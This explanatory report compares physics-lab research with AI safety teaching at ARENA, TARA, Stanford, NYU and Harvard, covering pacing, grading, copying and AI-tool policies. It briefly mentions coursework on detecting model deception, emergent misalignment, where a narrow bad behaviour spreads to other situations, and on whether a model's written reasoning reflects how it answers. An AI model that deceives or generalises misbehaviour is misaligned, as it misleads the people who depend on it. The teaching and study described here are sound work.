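In the Canadian data, the group that learned the cycle scored 68% on a mechanics test, compared with 72% for the control group, and 64% on an electricity and magnetism test, compared with 70%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the second came close (p = 0.052). These results don't establish that the new labs reduced knowledge, but a small loss remains possible.

ARENA's notebooks may teach more than these physics labs did. The physics students also had lectures and homework, so a lab could add little to what they already knew. In a bootcamp, the notebook may be the only place where someone learns how activation patching works, so replacing it with a project could leave them without that instruction.

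### Attitudes

Much of the research on attitudes uses E-CLASS, a survey of 30 statements about experiments, including one about following instructions without thinking about their purpose. Students gain a point for each answer that matches the experts' answer and lose a point for each that contradicts it, so scores range from −30 to 30.

Wilcox and Lewandowski (2016), in *Open-ended versus guided laboratory activities*, compared 4,915 students at 67 institutions. By the end of their courses, students who had done at least some open-ended work averaged 17.5, compared with 14.4 for those who had done only guided labs (d = 0.4). But nearly half of the first group were in more advanced courses, compared with 7% of the second. Separating the levels gives a fairer comparison:

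| Course level | Some open-ended work, before → after | Guided only, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 15.4 → 15.5 | 16.0 → 14.1 |
| Later years | 18.6 → 19.7 | 18.1 → 17.2 |

In the first year, open-ended work was associated with avoiding a decline, not with an improvement. The gap between the two kinds of course remained after Wilcox and Lewandowski adjusted for students' starting scores, gender, subject and year. However, instructors decided what counted as open-ended, and they may have differed in other ways too.

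In the survey, the more advanced courses with open-ended work had similar final E-CLASS scores whether they included a project lasting several weeks (19.8) or not (19.6). These results don't support the idea that longer projects are better. Projects may still teach skills that E-CLASS doesn't measure, such as managing a longer piece of work.

A structured course can also include time for students to reflect. *Students' attitudes toward experimental physics in a conceptual inquiry-based introductory physics lab* (Doucette, Clark and Singh, 2021) followed 701 students through three versions of a course. Replacing a traditional lab with a structured series of predictions and experiments did not change scores on the E-CLASS survey. Scores were better after the instructors added 10 to 20 minutes of reflection, with questions such as why predictions are useful in science. But several of these questions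 closely matched statements in the survey, so students may have learned what experts say without changing how they work.

High scores can also reflect who takes a course. At the University of Colorado, average scores at the start of three successive lab courses rose from 18.1 to 19.5 to 20.1. Wilcox and Lewandowski (2017), in *Improvement or selection?*, matched individual students' results and found that those who reached the third course had already averaged 21.0 at the start of the first, so the rise doesn't show that students were gradually learning to think like physicists. The fellowships that ARBOx participants won are hard to interpret for the same reason.

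### From physics labs to alignment courses

Most of these students were taking large introductory courses for credit, and many planned to become engineers. ARENA's participants are ungraded volunteers, often with research experience. They may need less encouragement to investigate, but they can make the same mistake as the students who wanted their pendulum to agree with the formula. Someone replicating a paper may keep changing the code until the graph matches the published one, then stop looking for bugs.

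Follow-up in these comparisons is short, extending at most into the next year's lab course, and none of the experiments measured whether students later did better research. A physics student can repeat a pendulum measurement in a minute, while someone training a language model may wait hours for each attempt and get far less practice in a week. Holmes and colleagues doubt that fully open project courses would work at the size of a typical introductory class. The evidence for better reasoning comes mainly from courses that teach students how to investigate and gradually give them more freedom, so it gives little support to a sprint that starts with only a question and no mentor.

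The cycle would be easy to add to ARENA's evaluations week. In the earlier comparison of 60 unsafe answers with 50, t′ is about 1.4, so it makes sense to collect more data. If the proportions stayed the same with 500 questions instead of 100, t′ would be about 3.2 and students could conclude that the models probably differ, although the larger sample would not fix badly written questions.

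## Bringing bootcamp notebooks into a university term

ARENA's notebooks are written for participants who have a whole day, a partner and a teaching assistant nearby. A university class may meet for 90 minutes a week, mix people who have trained neural networks with people who have not, and end in a grade. Time is the most obvious problem. An ARENA day contains about six hours of work, so a 12-week course with one 90-minute class a week has enough class time for only three ARENA days. ARENA's second iteration spent eight days on transformers and interpretability alone.

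### Which courses use them for credit

Few university teachers, if any, have said publicly that they use notebooks from ARENA, MLAB or ML4Good (a ten-day bootcamp) in a course for credit. There is no clear documented case at Oxford, ENS Paris-Saclay or Berkeley, or in a student-taught course. Some teachers may use them without saying so.

The University of Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) is fairly close to ARENA in content, though its public description doesn't mention ARENA. It ran four three-hour labs in one week, including one in which students patched activations in a large language model. The labs were for students in one doctoral training programme, who passed by taking part and writing a 1,500-word report on a way alignment can fail. Oxford's documented adaptation of ARENA is ARBOx, which a student group runs outside any degree. According to OAISI's *Apply to ARBOx2*, it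 is also open to people who don't study at Oxford.

In Paris, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which created the ML4Good bootcamp, also teaches accredited courses at ENS Ulm and in the MVA master's programme, which ENS Paris-Saclay hosts. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* lists seven two-hour sessions and a project based on its textbook, the AI Safety Atlas, and doesn't mention notebooks. UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026) is a graduate reading group in which a limited number of students can earn two units through attendance, participation and a group project.

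Universities seem to borrow reading lists more readily than notebooks. The University of Tartu's *Special Course in Machine Learning* (2023) followed a public online alignment curriculum and had students keep a weekly research journal. A reading list is easier to adopt because it doesn't need updating when a software library changes, and a student who has read only half of an article can still join the discussion.

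### Spreading the days over a term

The best-documented weekly version of ARENA is the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), which carries no academic credit. It ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025, using ARENA's curriculum with permission. Every Saturday from 9:30 to 5:00, participants heard a one-hour lecture and worked in pairs through roughly one day of ARENA material. They studied for another 3 hours 25 minutes in an average week, bringing the total to about 11 hours.

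At that pace, all of ARENA would have taken 25 weeks. TARA's organisers left out reinforcement learning, spent 11 weeks on foundations, interpretability and evaluations, and kept the last three weeks for projects. Several participants asked for the reinforcement learning chapter. The organisers think they could fit it in by improving the structure, and they also suggest removing the least useful programming problems.

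Nineteen of the 21 participants completed the programme, a good result for people with jobs or degrees. Each participant paid an A$150 bond and got A$165 back if they attended at least 10 of the 14 sessions and presented a project. Nobody had to pass a test, so the completion rate measures persistence more than learning. The 19 estimated, on average, a 42% chance of finishing the curriculum alone, which suggests that having a weekly appointment was valuable.

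TARA cost A$18,880, or about A$900 per participant, with free venues, volunteer organisers and a single paid teaching assistant who worked remotely. A university would also have rooms, but it could not reasonably expect students to attend on 14 Saturdays, as TARA did.

Saarland University's *Software Project* (2025) shows what fits into a normal timetable. The class met on Mondays for 90 minutes, a fifth of the length of a TARA Saturday. Between October and December, it covered six interpretability methods, including activation patching, probing and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features. It spent a week on each method, with a mini-lecture, a hands-on part and a small homework. From January to March, students worked independently on a project, with optional office hours. They gave an intermediate and a final presentation, and handed in a report and code at the end.

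The six methods together took up nine hours of class time, about as much as a day and a half of ARENA, so students did most of the work outside class. Master's students earned 8 credits and bachelor's students 12, and the instructor warned them to expect about as much work as a bachelor's thesis.

Saarland students learned the methods before starting their projects, while students at Northeastern University (2026) did both at once. Northeastern teams pitched a project in the first week of teaching, and then most Tuesdays introduced a method and most Thursdays were for project updates. In the week on probes, for example, the lecture covered methodological pitfalls and each team was to train a probe for the concept it was studying. Students taught this way can use each method immediately, but they need more supervision, and each Northeastern team included a mentor from Bau Lab. Saarland's order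 is easier to run with a small staff. There is no direct comparison of how much students learn from each approach.

### Mixed preparation

A university class often can't select people with similar skills the way a bootcamp can. ML4Good, which drew on both MLAB and ARENA, offers some notebooks in several versions. The notebooks for two reinforcement learning methods, DQN and A2C, come in "empty", "empty hard" and "complete" versions. Those on agents and on induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text, come in "normal" and "hard" versions. Judging by the names, the versions differ in how much help they give and whether the code is already there. Most other topics have only one version.

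Offering versions of a notebook with different amounts of help would suit a mixed class, because extra help can hinder students who no longer need it. In a weekly course, giving everyone the complete version after class also lets students who ran out of time start the next session with working code. But someone has to keep the versions consistent, because a correction made to only one will confuse students who compare notes. It is safer to generate them all from a single master notebook.

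Mixing skill levels within pairs is less promising. TARA changed the pairs every week so that people would meet each other and learn from different working styles. Participants were not always fully engaged, and some felt that the mismatch in skill held them back. A graded course adds another problem, because the stronger student's code can earn marks for both. Pairing people who did similarly on a ten-minute coding task at the start of the session would probably work better.

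Instructors may not be able to predict very well who will struggle from a list of previous courses. Woodside, the project manager of ML Safety Scholars, a summer programme that the Center for AI Safety ran in 2022, found no significant relationship between graduates' grades and whether they had previously taken an online machine learning course or advanced mathematics. The analysis left out everyone who had dropped out, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Woodside also thought that some students clearly lacked the programming background, and recommended asking future applicants for evidence that they could write a fairly large amount of code.

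### Deadlines and copying: ML Safety Scholars in 2022

The programme was built around *Introduction to ML Safety*, which the Center for AI Safety designed as a university course with lectures, readings, written work and programming assignments in Colab notebooks. The notebooks cover topics such as adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) and anomaly detection. The Scholars, mostly undergraduates, studied online for ten weeks, learning machine learning and deep learning before the safety material. The basic stipend was $4,500.

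Sixty-three students graduated and 41 dropped out. The most common reasons for leaving were personal, family or health problems (13 people) and wanting to spend the time on other things (12). Another eight found the content harder or more time-consuming than expected. The application had asked whether people were available for 30 to 40 hours a week, but many assumed this was an exaggeration. TARA asked for about a third of the time and lost a much smaller share of its participants, though the two groups also differed in age, selection and much else.

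Deadlines caused trouble too. Work for week 5 was due at the start of week 7, as is common at universities. Students on campus still go to lectures when they put off an assignment, but the Scholars watched theirs online, and many didn't start week 5 until week 6. Woodside recommends frequent deadlines, each immediately after the week in which students should do the work.

Students normally needed 70% to pass an assignment. Those who failed could resubmit, and nearly everyone who resubmitted passed. At first they had to pass every assignment. The organisers later excused two, because about six people would otherwise have been unlikely to graduate in time. Woodside regretted not announcing this at the beginning, when students could have chosen which two to skip.

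Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism, even though ChatGPT did not yet exist. Struggling students copied more, and Woodside thinks tight deadlines and the stipend contributed. One student didn't seem to know the rules for programming assignments. Woodside suggested a clear policy with examples and late days that students could use for any reason.

All this required a lot of staff. Teaching assistants held 16 office hours a week between them, graded every assignment and followed up when students handed nothing in. Woodside spent at least 30 hours a week on the programme. An ARENA assistant can notice a confused participant by walking past, but the Scholars' assistants often learned that a student was confused only when an assignment didn't arrive.

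### When everyone can get the answer

Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* mentions that ARENA publishes its solutions along with its exercises. Geva and Gottesman (2025), in *Interpretability of Large Language Models*, do the same for their graduate course at Tel Aviv University, where the schedule links to an exercise and its solution side by side. This helps someone who is stuck and wants to learn, but it is a problem when the exercise counts towards a grade, because a student can copy the solution or give the notebook to a coding agent. The instructor can still see from a passing test that the code works, but learns little about the student.

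Rules don't easily prevent students from handing in published solutions. In a 2026 University of Chicago course on interpretability, alignment and agents, students may not look at solutions online, but they may use tools such as Claude Code if they disclose it. A student who follows both rules may still hand in something very close to the published solution, because the tool can write it. The course also starts lectures with short quizzes on the readings.

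Other courses combine homework with an exam. UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) bases 40% of the grade on eight homeworks and 25% on a final quiz. In a general deep learning course in the MVA master's programme, CentraleSupélec (2025) had students do four notebooks at home in groups of up to three, then take a paper exam alone. An exam is a poor way to find out whether a student can debug a probe, though it does show whether they can explain one.

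Notebooks themselves can provide better evidence than the self-checking tests do. Suppose students have to write the simplest kind of truth probe, which subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones:

```python
def truth_direction(acts, is_true):
    """acts:    (statements, d_model)  one activation per statement
    is_true: (statements,)          True or False
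    """
    return acts[is_true].mean(dim=0) - acts[~is_true].mean(dim=0)
```

One student instead adds up the activations for true statements, subtracts those for false statements, and divides by half the total number of statements. Suppose, for simplicity, that each activation is a single number. If the true statements have activations of 3 and 5 and the false ones have 0 and 2, both methods give 3. If the true statements have 3, 4 and 5 and the only false statement has 1, the right answer is still 3, but the student's function returns 5.5.

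**Hidden tests.** An instructor can show students the balanced example and keep the unbalanced one as a hidden test. nbgrader, a free tool for grading Jupyter notebooks, supports this. The instructor writes one master notebook and marks the solutions and hidden tests with comments. nbgrader removes both from the students' copy and puts the tests back when it grades the work. Hidden tests catch mistakes like this one well, but a coding agent will probably write the correct line straight away, so passing them does little to show that a student understands it.

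**Explanation cells.** nbgrader also lets instructors mark cells for grading by hand. A student might have to explain what result would convince them that their probe isn't tracking truth. An AI model can answer that too, so it helps to ask about something specific to the student, such as why a prediction they made in class was wrong.

With **completion credit**, students get the marks for a serious attempt, whether or not the code works. This makes copying a perfect answer less tempting, so the tests can serve their intended purpose, though some students will still copy to save time. At Stanford, participation counts for 25% of the grade in one interpretability course.

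**Oral checks.** The student opens their notebook and answers questions about it for ten minutes. A good question here would be what the function returns if 90% of the statements are true. A student who had an agent write the code but then studied it can answer, which is fair if the course allows agents. Nervous students may do worse than they should, so it is better to allow a second attempt than to give a precise mark.

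The staff time depends on the class and the assignment. These are rough estimates for one assignment and 40 students, not measurements:

| Method | Assumption | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | 3 hours to write and try out, 1 hour for notebooks that crash | 4 hours the first time, about 1 hour when reused |
| Explanation cells | Two per student, 2 minutes each | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Completion credit | 30 seconds per student | 20 minutes |
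| Oral checks | 10 minutes per student, plus 2 minutes between students | 8 hours |

Weekly oral checks would take too much staff time for most courses. Two per student over a 12-week term would take 16 hours, or 80 minutes a week, which one assistant can manage. A sensible mixture would be completion credit for the code, one hand-graded explanation per assignment and two oral checks a term. Hidden tests could then be used only for feedback, so that students have less reason to get round them.

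### One ARENA day in two weekly sessions

ARENA's exercises on linear probes show how a bootcamp notebook might fit into a university term. According to *New ARENA material*, the exercises replicate *The Geometry of Truth*, a paper on how models represent true and false statements, and also cover Apollo Research's work on detecting deception. The plan below treats the replication as one day of material and makes the deception part optional. Nobody has tried this plan with students.

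Before the first session, the instructor has to plan for limited graphics card memory. The weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct take up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision, roughly all the memory of the card that free Colab users typically get. One layer's activations for the 1,594 city sentences in the earlier example take up only about 13 megabytes, so the instructor can run the large model once and share the activations as a file. Students still practise extracting activations on GPT-2 small, which runs easily on a free account. The instructor should also save a copy of the notebook and pin the library versions, so that an update in week 4 doesn't break it.

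| | Core | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Before session 1 (20 min) | Run the setup cell and load the activation file | Read the introduction to *The Geometry of Truth* |
| Session 1 (90 min) | Short lecture (10). In pairs, extract the last activation from ten sentences of different lengths (35). Write `truth_direction` and plot its score at each layer (35). Predict how it will do on negated sentences (10) | Train a logistic probe and compare it |
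| Homework 1 (60 min) | Finish the two functions, then compare them with the complete version | Repeat the plot for another model |
| Session 2 (90 min) | Recap from working code (10). Test the negated sentences at several layers (35). Write 20 sentences of a different kind that might break the probe, and test them (35). Discuss (10) | Look for a layer where the probe survives every test |
| Homework 2 (60 min) | Explain in 200 words where the prediction was right or wrong | Start the deception probes |

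The core takes 5 hours 20 minutes, slightly less than an ARENA day. The sentences in the extraction exercise vary in length so that students have to handle padding, which the random-input test for the logit-difference exercise didn't require. The second session needs the large model for new sentences, so the instructor should either run the model on a shared machine that students can send sentences to or have students use a smaller model.

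Students write their predictions in class and hand them in at the end of session 1, so an agent can't change them afterwards. They may well expect a probe with an excellent score to handle "not". The instructor has to run the whole exercise beforehand, because the layers where a probe fails may depend on how it was built. The trained probe that Poulis and colleagues tested got negated sentences backwards at layers 4 to 10, but one built from a simple difference of averages might get them backwards at other layers.

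An instructor can decide what else to cut by working backwards from session 2, for which students need to know how to extract activations from a model, what the direction means and how to read the score. The logistic probe is optional because students can discover that the first probe fails without it. Optional work should earn no marks, or anxious students will treat it as compulsory and the six hours will become ten.

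In a 12-week term with one session a week, four ARENA days take eight weeks and leave four weeks for a project. TARA estimates that the full curriculum has about 25 days, so the instructor has to leave out most of it. It makes sense to choose days that suit the projects students are likely to do. A class that will mostly run evaluations, for instance, could skip sparse autoencoders and spend two of its four days on writing questions and judging whether a difference between models is real.

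## Two Stanford courses that take away part of the guidance

A guided notebook gives students several kinds of help, including the program's structure, the order of the steps, explanations and tests. Two Stanford courses from spring 2026 each remove some of this help. CS 336, Language Modeling from Scratch, keeps the explanations and tests but gives students almost no starter code. CS 221M, Mechanistic Interpretability, begins with notebooks and then has students write and explain their own implementation.

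### CS 336: an empty folder and a set of tests

In the first of five assignments, students build a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), a transformer and the code that trains it. Percy Liang, who teaches the course with Tatsu Hashimoto, thinks researchers are losing touch with the technical details of language models. *stanford cs336 spring 2025* quotes his remedy, which is to have students build everything.

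Stanford's *CS336 Assignment 1 (basics)* (2026), a 47-page handout, explains each component, often with a formula and recommended inputs and outputs. Students write their code in a folder that is empty apart from an optional helper for splitting up a large text file. They may use PyTorch's basic operations but not its ready-made layers, including the one that only multiplies by a matrix.

The tests call student code through adapters because the staff don't know what students will name their functions or how they will organise them. An adapter is a short function with a fixed name that passes the test's inputs to the student's code and returns the result. Students fill in the adapters but may not put any real logic in them or edit the tests.

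### Attention, from specification to passing test

One five-point problem is to implement attention, for which the handout supplies the formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Each token has a query, a key and a value, which are the rows of Q, K and V. Multiplying queries by keys gives a score for every pair of tokens, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key. Softmax turns the scores into weights, as in the network that finds the largest digit, and each token's output is a weighted average of the values. The function must also accept a mask, a grid of True and False entries that shows which tokens can contribute to each token's output. Without a mask, a model learning to predict the next word could use that word as input.

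A student might write this in a file of their own:

```python
def attend(queries, keys, values, mask=None):
    scores = queries @ keys.transpose(-2, -1)
    scores = scores / math.sqrt(queries.shape[-1])
    if mask is not None:
        scores = scores.masked_fill(~mask, float("-inf"))
    return my_softmax(scores, dim=-1) @ values
```

The adapter, slightly simplified, then needs one line:

```python
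def run_scaled_dot_product_attention(Q, K, V, mask=None):
    return attend(queries=Q, keys=K, values=V, mask=mask)
```

Two tests call this adapter, one with three-dimensional inputs and one with four-dimensional inputs. The extra dimension is for the attention heads, which a transformer runs in parallel. `keys.transpose(1, 2)` passes the first test, but in the second it swaps the wrong dimensions and usually crashes the program. Counting dimensions from the end, as above, works in both cases.

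A student can make a less obvious mistake with the mask. Suppose a token's scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 3, and the mask hides the third. The correct weights are 73%, 27% and 0%. If the student replaces the hidden score with 0 instead of minus infinity, the weights become 67%, 24% and 9%, and some information from the hidden token still leaks through.

Under the CS 336 handout, attention must be a function, but students decide what to call it, which file to put it in and how to build the mask. A fill-in notebook would supply the function's name, its inputs and probably the line that handles the mask. CS 336 students also decide whether each layer stores its own copy of the numbers that encode token positions or all layers share one. They have to work with a poor design for longer than notebook students usually do, because the second assignment has them profile the model from the first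 and make its training code run across several processors.

The handout still breaks the transformer into parts and puts them in order, so students practise designing a program but not deciding which parts a transformer needs.

### Tests that fit everyone's program

Adapters can also introduce mistakes. In Stanford CS336's *spring2024 assignment1 basics* (2024), the attention adapter received the keys before the queries, so a student whose function took queries first could easily swap them. Because queries and keys can have the same shape, Python might raise no error, but the result would not match the staff's saved output. The 2024 version also used True in the mask to hide a token, whereas in 2026 True means that the model may attend to it. An old solution copied from the internet would therefore attend to the tokens it should ignore and ignore the rest.

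The staff make mistakes too. They released six updates within two weeks of publishing the 2024 assignment. One corrected tokenizer tests whose expected answers broke ties the wrong way, and a later fix corrected a test that compared the wrong tensors. A faulty test can make a student spend hours looking for a bug in correct code, and in a large class many students will do so at the same time.

### Experiments, workload and cost

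Once the model works, students run experiments on it. They search for a good learning rate, explain how they searched, and log everything they tried. ARENA's notebooks mostly supply such settings, so CS 336 students get practice finding them that ARENA participants miss. The handout gives a target for the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on. Students also run ablations, removing or replacing a component to see what it contributed.

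The last problem is much more open. Students may change the model however they like to get the lowest validation loss after at most 45 minutes of training on one B200, a powerful data-centre chip, and they post the result on a class leaderboard. The problem is worth only 6 of the assignment's 109 points, and the handout warns that changes that help here may not help in larger training runs. Students choose the method but don't have to consider whether validation loss is the right measure.

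The budget for all the experiments is 17 hours on a B200, including 10 for the leaderboard. Someone following the course from home would pay about $106 at the price the CS 336 course page lists for Modal, which sponsors the course's computing. The handout also has a version for laptops, with less training and an easier target. The staff's code took 36 minutes to complete this shorter run on a high-end Apple laptop.

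The course is worth 5 units, and the staff warn that students will write at least ten times as much code as in other classes. They expect students to be proficient in Python and very familiar with PyTorch. That makes the lack of starter code more reasonable than it would be for beginners, who did better with partly written programs in van Merriënboer's experiments. The five assignments take up the whole term, from 30 March to 3 June, and each student gets six late days.

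The alignment assignment comes last, and students have two weeks to do it. They use worked solutions and reinforcement learning to train language models to reason about mathematics problems. An optional second part covers safety methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A student can therefore finish the course without doing any safety work.

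### An AI assistant that may not write code

Stanford CS336 (2025) allowed students to ask a language model about concepts or low-level programming, but not to have it solve a problem. The stricter 2026 handout bans the use of AI tools, including coding agents and AI autocomplete, to implement any part of any assignment. But a few lines later it only "strongly encourages" students to turn AI autocomplete off, so a student could reasonably be unsure whether autocomplete is banned.

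The staff also supply a file of instructions that students must use with any AI agent they consult. According to Stanford CS336's *AI Agent Guidelines for CS336 at Stanford* (2026), an agent should act as a teaching assistant. It may explain error messages, ask questions and suggest checks, but it may not write Python or pseudocode, edit the student's files or run commands.

In one sample conversation, a student asks what is wrong with their mask. The agent asks what they have tried. It then lists three things to check, including whether hidden positions get a very negative value rather than zero, and suggests printing the scores for a three-token sequence. The student still has to find and fix the bug, but the agent has already done a large part of the debugging by supplying the test.

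Another sample shows how hard it is to write good hints in advance. A student asks how to speed up a slow tokenizer, and the answer given as a good example is about GPU utilisation and communication between processors. The tokenizer exercise doesn't use a GPU, so this answer would mislead the student.

Students can delete the file or open a different chatbot. Many people in Shen and Tamkin's pilots ignored a similar ban, and they had less to gain from AI than students with a grade at stake. The file may be more useful to researchers, since it is a ready-made version of the hints-only assistant that ARENA could compare with one that writes code.

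### Reuse at New York University

Greg Durrett adapted the first assignment, with Stanford's permission, for a spring 2026 course at New York University. NYU's *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 1* (2026) keeps the adapters, the fixed tests and the ban on ready-made layers. It uses only TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and ends with ablations instead of a leaderboard. In Stanford's 2026 version, the leaderboard and the other training run on web text account for 12 of the 17 GPU hours. Cutting both is an effective way to save money, but it also removes the most open-ended problem.

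An autograder at NYU runs the tests, and students hand in all their code, including parts that no test covers. Durrett's staff also handle student support, and the handout tells students not to send questions to Stanford. The tests work with any program that has the right adapters, so another university can reuse them without making its students organise their code in the same way.

### CS 221M: from filling in notebooks to writing one

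Stanford CS 221M spends its first five weeks on lectures, and seven of the ten 80-minute sessions have a notebook. The notebooks cover topics such as probes, steering and designing counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that researchers compare with the originals. The probes notebook accompanies the lecture *Probes*, on reading information from a model's activations. Given "the Eiffel Tower is in", a model has to predict "Paris", but its activations may also contain the information that the tower is a monument.

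Students who attend regularly and report their absences get full marks for participation, so nobody has much reason to copy an answer. Students who miss a notebook session complete the notebook on their own and hand it in.

The remaining 75% of the grade comes from a project. Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus* discourages replicating a whole paper, since most interpretability papers already come with code that does this. Students instead write a walk-through of one key figure that covers its motivation, method and analysis. They hand in either a notebook that mixes code and explanation or a code repository with a one-page report.

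This puts students in the position of an exercise author such as McDougall, who also replicates a result before explaining it. Students have to decide what a reader needs to know first, where to divide the code and which details to leave out. Unlike an exercise author, they don't have to create gaps for someone else to fill or write tests for those gaps.

#### What the explanation has to cover

An example from the course's lecture on causal methods shows what such a project might involve. In *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Geiger asks how a transformer adds two-digit numbers. One hypothesis is that it adds the units, stores whether there is a 1 to carry, and uses that information when it adds the tens.

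To test this, a researcher lets the model read 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and replaces one of its activations with the corresponding one from 30 + 47, which doesn't. The result depends on what that activation contains:

| What the replaced activation contains | Model's answer to 17 + 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 42 |
| Only the carry | 32 |
| The carry and the units digit | 37 |
| The whole answer | 77 |

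In a guided exercise, the instructor would choose the two sums and supply the function that swaps the activations. A group writing its own walk-through has to explain why 30 + 47 is a good choice. With 38 + 47, both sums would need a carry, so the answer would stay at 42 even if the activation stored the carry.

Writing the explanation can also expose mistakes. Geiger's slides define the carry as 1 if the units add up to more than 10, but the threshold should be 10 or more. A group that copied this rule into its code would get 30 for 13 + 27 instead of 40.

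#### Grading and mentors

The staff grade the project on whether the students replicated a key figure and whether another student from the course could follow the code and explanation well enough to get the gist of the paper. The second criterion is unusual for a programming assignment and easy to check. A classmate could read the walk-through for 20 minutes and then explain the figure without looking at it. The syllabus doesn't require this check, but it would be more reliable than having an expert guess what a beginner would understand.

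Students can work in groups of two or three, and each group gets a mentor, either a PhD or an industry researcher in the field. The mentor advises on both the project and its presentation, and there is a check-in about three weeks before the presentations. If 60 students worked in groups of three and each mentor took one group, the course would need 20 mentors. More than 200 people applied in 2026, and the staff cited limits on mentors, teaching staff and computing power among the reasons they couldn't admit more.

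The syllabus has no rule on AI tools. A coding agent could probably adapt a paper's published code and write a readable explanation, which would satisfy both grading questions. During the presentation, the staff can find out what the students understand, for instance by asking what would have happened with 38 + 47.

### Who decides what

The four questions from the beginning show how differently the two courses reduce guidance:

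| | CS 336 components | CS 336 leaderboard | CS 221M project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question? | Staff | Staff | The paper's authors |
| Who breaks it into steps? | Staff, but students design the program | Student | Students, with a mentor |
| Who writes the code? | Student | Student | Students, often with the paper's code available |
| Who decides whether the answer is right? | Automated tests | The validation loss | Staff, using the published figure and the clarity of the explanation |

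CS 336 students write far more code, while CS 221M students have more control over the steps and the explanation. For someone who wants to do alignment research and has a coding agent, practice in deciding the steps and the explanation is probably harder to find. But a person who has never built a transformer may struggle to notice when an agent has swapped the queries and keys. No published work seems to compare what students from the two courses can do afterwards.

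Neither course requires students to find a new research question, which is a sensible limit for a ten-week course. Finding a good question takes knowledge of the field that many students are only starting to acquire, and they can spend the whole project on a bad one. Students can also learn a lot from problems that other people have already solved, as the comparison of two Cornell labs suggests.

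The bigger weakness is that students in CS 221M know what the figure should look like. If theirs matches, they have little reason to look for a mistake, and if it doesn't, they will probably blame themselves rather than the paper. The grading questions don't cover whether the figure supports the paper's claim. Harvard's AI safety course partly deals with this by requiring students to change the replication. A smaller fix would be for each group to write down, before running the experiment, which result would count against the claim. For example, a result of 37 would count against the claim that an activation stores only the carry.

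## Harvard's AI safety course: replications with an open-ended change

Students in Stanford's CS 221M reproduce a published figure and explain it. In Harvard's CS 2881, students also had to change something about the experiment, so nobody knew the result of that part in advance. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also works part-time on OpenAI's alignment team, first taught the course in autumn 2025. The class met once a week for nearly three hours, mostly for lectures and discussion, and students did their practical work in replications and projects.

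### The assignments

Barak capped the class size because computing power was limited and he wanted to keep discussion workable. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, head teaching assistant Roy Rinberg reports that 274 people filled in an interest form and about 70 took the course. Around half of the students were experienced undergraduates. The rest were graduate students, perhaps a fifth of them working towards PhDs.

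Homework Zero was due on 4 August, a month before the first lecture. Applicants had to replicate a result on emergent misalignment, in which a narrow bad behaviour spreads to unrelated situations. ARENA's newer exercises also cover this topic. Barak's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* promised applicants code, instructions and up to $40 for computing. Completing the homework did not guarantee a place, as the staff also considered applicants' interest and background. Woodside had wanted evidence that applicants to ML Safety Scholars could write a fair amount of code, and this homework provided similar evidence.

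For the midterm, groups of students replicated one of five papers that the staff suggested, with a small open-ended change. For instance, they could test whether different prompts affected the result, or whether it held for another model or dataset. Each group could claim back up to about $50 of expenses.

The final project required a paper of 5 to 10 pages and a poster, and most students worked in groups of two to four. Each of the roughly 23 projects had a budget of about $500, but most groups spent much less. Groups could extend a replication or pursue a new question. One extended replication examined whether the reasoning a model writes down reflects how it reaches its answer, and two of the groups with new questions looked for ways to identify an unknown model from its answers to as few queries as possible. For projects on new questions, the staff paid more attention to the literature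 review, the design of the evaluations and the "theory of change", an account of how the work could make a difference.

Some projects fell between the two. Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) lists one on subliminal learning, a published finding that a model can pick up another model's traits, such as liking owls, from seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. The group started from this finding and investigated how it works.

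| | Homework Zero | Midterm | New-question project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question? | Staff | Staff for the replication, students for the change | Students, with suggestions from staff |
| Who breaks it into steps? | Staff and the original paper | The paper for the replication, students for the change | Students, after meeting a teaching assistant |
| Who writes the code? | Students, starting from supplied code | Students, sometimes with the paper's code | Students |
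| Who decides whether the answer is right? | Staff, using the published result | Staff, with a published figure for the replication only | Staff, without a published answer |

In most weeks, a group of about four volunteers also ran a small experiment related to the lecture and presented it in 15 minutes. The first week's experiment tested whether training a model on a well-behaved model's answers would improve its behaviour elsewhere. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak (2025) was pleasantly surprised by how much the groups managed in so little time. He thinks it helps to present failed attempts, because researchers usually hear only about the finished product. Rinberg also liked the presentations but thought the groups needed clearer guidance and some credit for their work.

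### Why replicate a figure and then change something

Rinberg wanted assignments that are hard to do and easy to check. Recreating a paper's main figure comes fairly close, because students have to get the data, training and measurements right, and a grader can then compare their figure with the published one. Students must also add a "meaningful spin-off", which forces them to go a bit beyond running a coding agent on the paper's existing code.

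He thinks such changes could also be useful outside the classroom, because many AI safety papers amount to "we tried a thing and it worked", and universities could find out when those results fail to hold. With about 20 groups and five papers, roughly four groups might work on the same paper. If each tried a different model, the class could learn more about the result's robustness than any one group could.

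Rinberg thought the format worked reasonably well in 2025, but he warned that AI tools might eventually make it too easy. Students were allowed to use AI as much as they could, but Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) explains that staff would expect more ambitious work in return.

A year later, Kästner (2026) reported in *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework assignments* that AI agents could complete every assignment in his upper-level course on building software around machine learning models. He stopped using homework to test understanding and relied instead on conversations with teaching assistants, exams and a video demonstration. His assignments differ from Harvard's, but an agent that can replicate a figure can probably also swap in another model and rerun the experiment.

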